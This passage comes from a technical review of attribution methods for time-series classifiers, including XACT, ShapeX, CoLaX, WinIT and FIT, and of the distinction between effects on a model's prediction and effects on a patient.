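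*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) introduced XACT, which learns a mask over time and frequency together. The mask has to preserve the classifier's output while staying small and smooth. An optional penalty applies when the mask marks cells with almost no signal. The method also works with wavelets, which locate fast changes more precisely in time and slow ones more precisely in frequency.

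The synthetic task uses the tones of a telephone keypad. Two frequencies in one of ten windows identify the key, and up to four irrelevant frequencies may be just as loud. On average, 97 per cent of the two cells ranked highest by XACT were correct, compared with 93 per cent for FreqRISE and 84 per cent for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network. Average precision was nearly the same for XACT (0.970) and FreqRISE (0.969).

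No method was best on every measure for sleep recordings and spoken digits. XACT's maps were sparser than FreqRISE's, but in five of six comparisons XACT's maps changed the most when the input changed slightly. FreqRISE did best when Frehr and colleagues rebuilt recordings from the top-ranked cells. On the sleep data, the average probability of the true class soon reached 0.95, although the classifier is right about only 80 per cent of complete recordings. The partial recordings thus favoured the true class more strongly than the complete ones did, perhaps because they left out evidence for other sleep stages. A high score on such a test does not mean that the map describes how the classifier handles the full recording.

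### Removing shapes: ShapeX and CoLaX

ShapeX, the method of Huang and colleagues, slides each learned shapelet along the series to find where it matches. Each shapelet's segment consists of all the time steps where the match exceeds a threshold. ShapeX then computes a Shapley value for each segment.

This definition handles repeated signals fairly well. If the spikes at steps 4 and 6 match the same shapelet, they belong to one segment and are removed together, so the segment gets the full 0.8 whichever rule the classifier follows. Two different shapes that duplicate each other's signal remain separate segments. To save time, ShapeX varies only the segments connected to the one it is scoring, which reduces the stated complexity per segment from O(N!) to O(N). If a duplicate lies outside that group, ShapeX doesn't vary it, and the two segments may not share credit equally as they usually would.

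Huang and colleagues report an average AUPRC gain of 58 per cent over the next best method on four tasks with planted patterns. The pattern is as high as the background wave in one of these tasks, MCC-E, and higher than the wave in another, MCC-H.

| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.660 |
| TimeX | 0.369 | 0.444 | 0.472 |
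| Dynamask | 0.325 | 0.351 | 0.328 |

The ShapeX paper interprets the lower scores of TimeX and TimeX++ on MCC-E as a sign that these methods tend to mark outliers. ShapeX also had the highest average across 112 public datasets in a test that removed the lowest-ranked time steps first.

As with TimeX++, however, the electrocardiogram result provides little information about the classifier. Using the shapelet matches as scores, without Shapley values, still gave an AUPRC of 0.698, higher than TimeX++. Huang and colleagues describe training the shapelets on labelled series without using the classifier under study. The method also depends on well-chosen shapelets. Removing the training term that keeps them different from one another lowered AUPRC to 0.367, and an analyst has to set their number, length and matching threshold for each dataset.

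Zhang and colleagues designed CoLaX for patterns whose meaning depends on the rest of the series. For example, a racing heartbeat may be normal during exercise but alarming at rest. CoLaX learns a summary of the whole series, uses it to strengthen or weaken each local match, and computes Shapley values for the resulting segments. On synthetic data where the relevance of identical patterns depends on context, its AUPRC was on average 30 per cent higher than that of the strongest competing method.

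The map still scores only the segments. The rest of the series is never removed, so it gets a score of zero. The map may therefore highlight a heartbeat but not the hour of exercise that changed its meaning. To see how context affects the result, an analyst can insert the same pattern into a calm series and an agitated one, then compare the effect of removing it from each.

### When the generator fits badly

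For a single removal, a badly fitted generator adds an error to the score:

error in the score = average output with correct replacements − average output with the generator's replacements.

This error does not occur when the only channel removed is one the classifier ignores, and it is larger for more sensitive classifiers.

For example, a channel might rise by 1 unit an hour while the classifier adds 0.02 to the risk for every unit. A generator that models the trend correctly predicts the next ten values exactly, so removing them doesn't change the risk. A generator that predicts a level channel is 10 units too low by the tenth hour, and WinIT records a change in risk of 0.20. The bad forecast reveals that the classifier uses the channel, but the size of the score depends on the forecast error. A ranking of several trending channels therefore partly reflects how badly the generator predicts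 each one.

In FIT the same fault tends to lower scores, because FIT keeps the channel under study and generates the others. Suppose the risk rises from 0.50 to 0.60, a total change of 0.020 nats. With good replacements for the other channels, keeping the new heart rate gives a risk of 0.58 and a score of 0.019, close to the maximum. If the generator sets the other channels too low and the risk is 0.40, the heart rate scores −0.061. A user would see negative scores for most channels even though the prediction clearly changed.

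Sudden changes of regime violate a different assumption, that the next value is normally distributed. If a channel stays at 10 before a machine starts and at 20 afterwards, and the next value is equally likely to be either, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance is centred on 15. More than half of its samples fall between 11 and 19, values the channel never takes.

Irregular sampling can also give the generator the wrong spread. Suppose staff measure a laboratory value every 12 hours and preprocessing copies it forward to the hourly steps in between. The value stays the same in 11 steps out of 12 and changes with a standard deviation of 6 in the twelfth. A normal distribution fitted to all the changes has a standard deviation of 1.7, which is too wide for the copies and too narrow for a new result. Giving the generator the time since the last test would help.

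The best check is to hide parts of held-out records, let the generator fill them in, and compare the classifier's average output on the filled records with its average on the originals. If the generator is correct, the two averages will match, apart from sampling noise. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the comparison should be repeated within groups such as rising series, falling series and series with long gaps. These groups should be chosen using only the values that stay visible.

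### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Some disagreement between methods is legitimate, as the two-spike table shows. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends the methods because each may capture a different perspective on a model. It adds that an explanation may be unstable if it depends more on the choice of method than on the model.

They measured agreement on welding, machine-tool and electrocardiogram data, using LIME, RISE, integrated gradients, plain gradients and, for some networks, attention weights. Agreement is the cosine similarity between two maps, which is 1 when the maps are proportional. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 for classifiers that read the raw series and from 0.73 to 0.90 for classifiers that read a version compressed into discrete symbols.

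Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to. Agreement also does not show that the maps are right. On the machine-tool data, the maps for one transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.83, yet removing the top-ranked observations did no more damage than removing random ones. That classifier's F1 score under random removal was 0.49, the score a model would get by always predicting the class that makes up 96 per cent of the data, so the methods may have produced similar maps for a classifier that ignored its input.

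Hahn and colleagues also retrained each classifier with five random seeds. LIME's maps changed least between seeds, followed by RISE's, and those of the gradient methods changed more. This comparison measures whether separately trained networks get similar maps, but a difference may be correct if the networks learned different solutions.

Repeated runs on one fixed classifier are a stricter test, because any change in the attributions must come from the explainer. *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (2022) describes high variance between such runs as a well-known disadvantage of methods that learn a perturbation. Duplicate signals are one likely cause, since a randomly initialized mask can converge on either copy. An analyst can run the method ten times and count how often each segment ranks among the top few. If two segments alternate in the top ranks, removing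 both at once will show whether they are duplicates.

*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) finds that explanations conflict across overlapping sliding windows, so the same reading can look important in one window and unimportant in the next. Part of the difference may be genuine, because each window gives the classifier a different context. But if moving the window by one step changes the saliency map and hardly changes the prediction, the explainer is suspect.

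### What moves the classifier and what harms the patient

Several recent papers describe their explanations as causal. Huang and colleagues prove that ShapeX's Shapley value equals an average treatment effect, where the "treatment" is keeping a segment instead of masking it. They state that this effect is on the model's prediction, not the true outcome. The causal claim is sound in that sense because the analyst intervenes on the input, but it holds only for the chosen replacement and, under sampling, only on average.

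*TimeSAE* also defines a causal effect as a change in the model's output, in this case when a learned concept is changed. It proves that the approximate effects keep the true order if the approximation error is small enough, but an analyst rarely knows how small the error is.

*CausalConceptTS* (2024) separates causal from associational attributions for predefined segments. It uses diffusion models, a type of generative model, to estimate what the classifier would have predicted if a segment had been different. The two kinds of attribution were often similar but differed in important details in every task. Here too, the outcome being explained is the classifier's decision, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the quality of the diffusion model.

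Perturbing a record does not show what would happen to the patient. An infection may cause both a fever and a death, while the classifier receives only the temperature. Replacing 40 °C with 37 °C in the record lowers the predicted risk, but a drug that lowers the temperature does not treat the infection. Treatments can mislead in the opposite direction. Doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so a classifier may learn to predict a higher risk whenever the record includes the drug, and an accurate map will then show a life-saving treatment as raising the predicted risk of death.

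An explainer can change a patient's record in ways that are impossible in the patient's body. For example, it routinely changes mean arterial pressure while holding systolic and diastolic pressure fixed, which no doctor can do because mean pressure depends on the other two. Before acting on a highly ranked measurement, a hospital should ask what intervention would change it, and whether a trial, or a causal study that accounts for how doctors choose treatments, has found that this intervention helps.
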